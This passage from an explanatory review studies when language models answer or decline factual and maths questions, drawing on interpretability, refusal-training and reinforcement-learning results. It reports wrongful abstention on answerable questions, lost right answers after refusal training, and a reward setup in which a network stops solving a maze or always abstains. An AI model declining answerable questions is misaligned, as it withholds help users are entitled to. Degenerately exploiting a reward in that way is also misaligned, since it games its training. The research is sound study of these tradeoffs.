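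They then attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and MLP, and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. A median of 5.2 percent of these components were important. Those that promoted answering tended to act earlier, while those that promoted abstention were mostly near the end of the network. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the late push toward abstention is often too weak to override the earlier push toward answering. This is nearly the opposite of the claim that late heads in one-billion-parameter models suppress uncertainty.

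Their other results do not fit a simple competition between components that promote answering and components that promote abstention. Removing the components that promote answering mostly turned abstentions into answers, when it should have made the model abstain more. These components also seem to carry much of the information about which questions are answerable. The models also wrongly abstained on 32 percent of the answerable questions, so more caution alone would not correct their errors. Tripling the output of the components that promote abstention reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30 to 20 percent, but raised wrongful abstentions to 42 percent.

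A small classifier that read the important components directly cut wrongful abstentions to 12.7 percent and raised the share of correct decisions from about 69 to 81 percent. The components therefore contain information that the models do not fully use.

### Is the signal doubt at all?

A signal that researchers can decode may not represent uncertainty. The LessWrong probe may have detected the type of question, and Brzezinka's probes may partly detect popularity or spelling. Even if a model has learned that a name is rare, it has not necessarily learned to decline to answer.

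Steering Gemma-4-12B along a direction derived from familiarity can control its refusals, but that model already refused without steering. Brzezinka has not tried the same steering on Bielik or Qwen3. It is therefore still unclear whether models that never refuse have an inactive mechanism for refusal or would need training to create one.

The large differences between models of similar size favor explanations based on training. Explanations involving rewards, training examples and the connection between the decoded property and the output are compatible, since rewards and examples could determine whether that connection forms. If the decoded property is not doubt, however, strengthening the connection could make a model decline the wrong questions.

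### Teaching models to decline

Cheang and colleagues tested how well refusal training generalizes in LLaMA-3-8B. They trained one version to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly. They trained a second version to decline questions that had produced associated errors. The table shows how often each version declined new questions.

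| Questions, by the model's original answer | Trained on unassociated errors | Trained on associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated error | 82% | 23.5% |
| Associated error | 28% | 33% |
| Right answer | 29.5% | not reported |

The first version learned to decline questions about people it knew little about, but it declined questions that had led to associated errors no more often than questions it had originally answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors barely helped. Both results fit the researchers' view that activations mainly reflect recall rather than truth.

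If the first version's refusal rates held for the full set of questions, it would avoid about 6,450 errors but lose about 1,030 right answers. Just over half of its remaining answers would be right, up from 29 percent.

The choice of training examples may make this problem worse. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) argues that sorting examples by whether the model answered correctly gives noisy labels near the boundary of its knowledge. For example, if a model gets a birthplace right half the time, the fact may be labeled known or unknown depending on which attempt is used. They report that models trained on such labels abstain or make up answers at high rates.

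Arora and colleagues avoid these labels by letting the model learn from the results of its own attempts. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on maths problems, with a reward for abstaining. Standard reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, could produce a model that always abstained. Once a model abstains on almost every attempt, it rarely produces a correct solution to learn from. In a simpler maze task, a network given a reward of 0.1 for taking a safe exit stopped using the exit, while a reward of 0.3 or more led it to stop solving the maze.

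They therefore changed the quantity that training maximizes:

objective = (1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log(1 − P(wrong))

The logarithms keep rare successes important, because raising the chance of a right answer from 1 to 2 percent increases log P(right) as much as raising it from 50 to 100 percent. Instructions in the prompt, such as "avoid guessing", specify how cautious the model should be.

On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 percent. Right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points compared with training that rewarded only success. If the model trained only for success attempted every problem, it solved about 21 percent of them, so the cautious setting solved roughly one-seventh fewer. The cautious setting would then produce about 18 right answers, 9 wrong answers and 73 abstentions per 100 problems.

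That is a much better tradeoff than Cheang and colleagues obtained, but it may be easier to learn in maths. A model's working on a maths problem can reveal contradictions or an unfinished argument before it gives an answer. When asked who Roman Lewandowicz is, the model has no such working to check, so it must rely largely on whatever its activations encode about the name.
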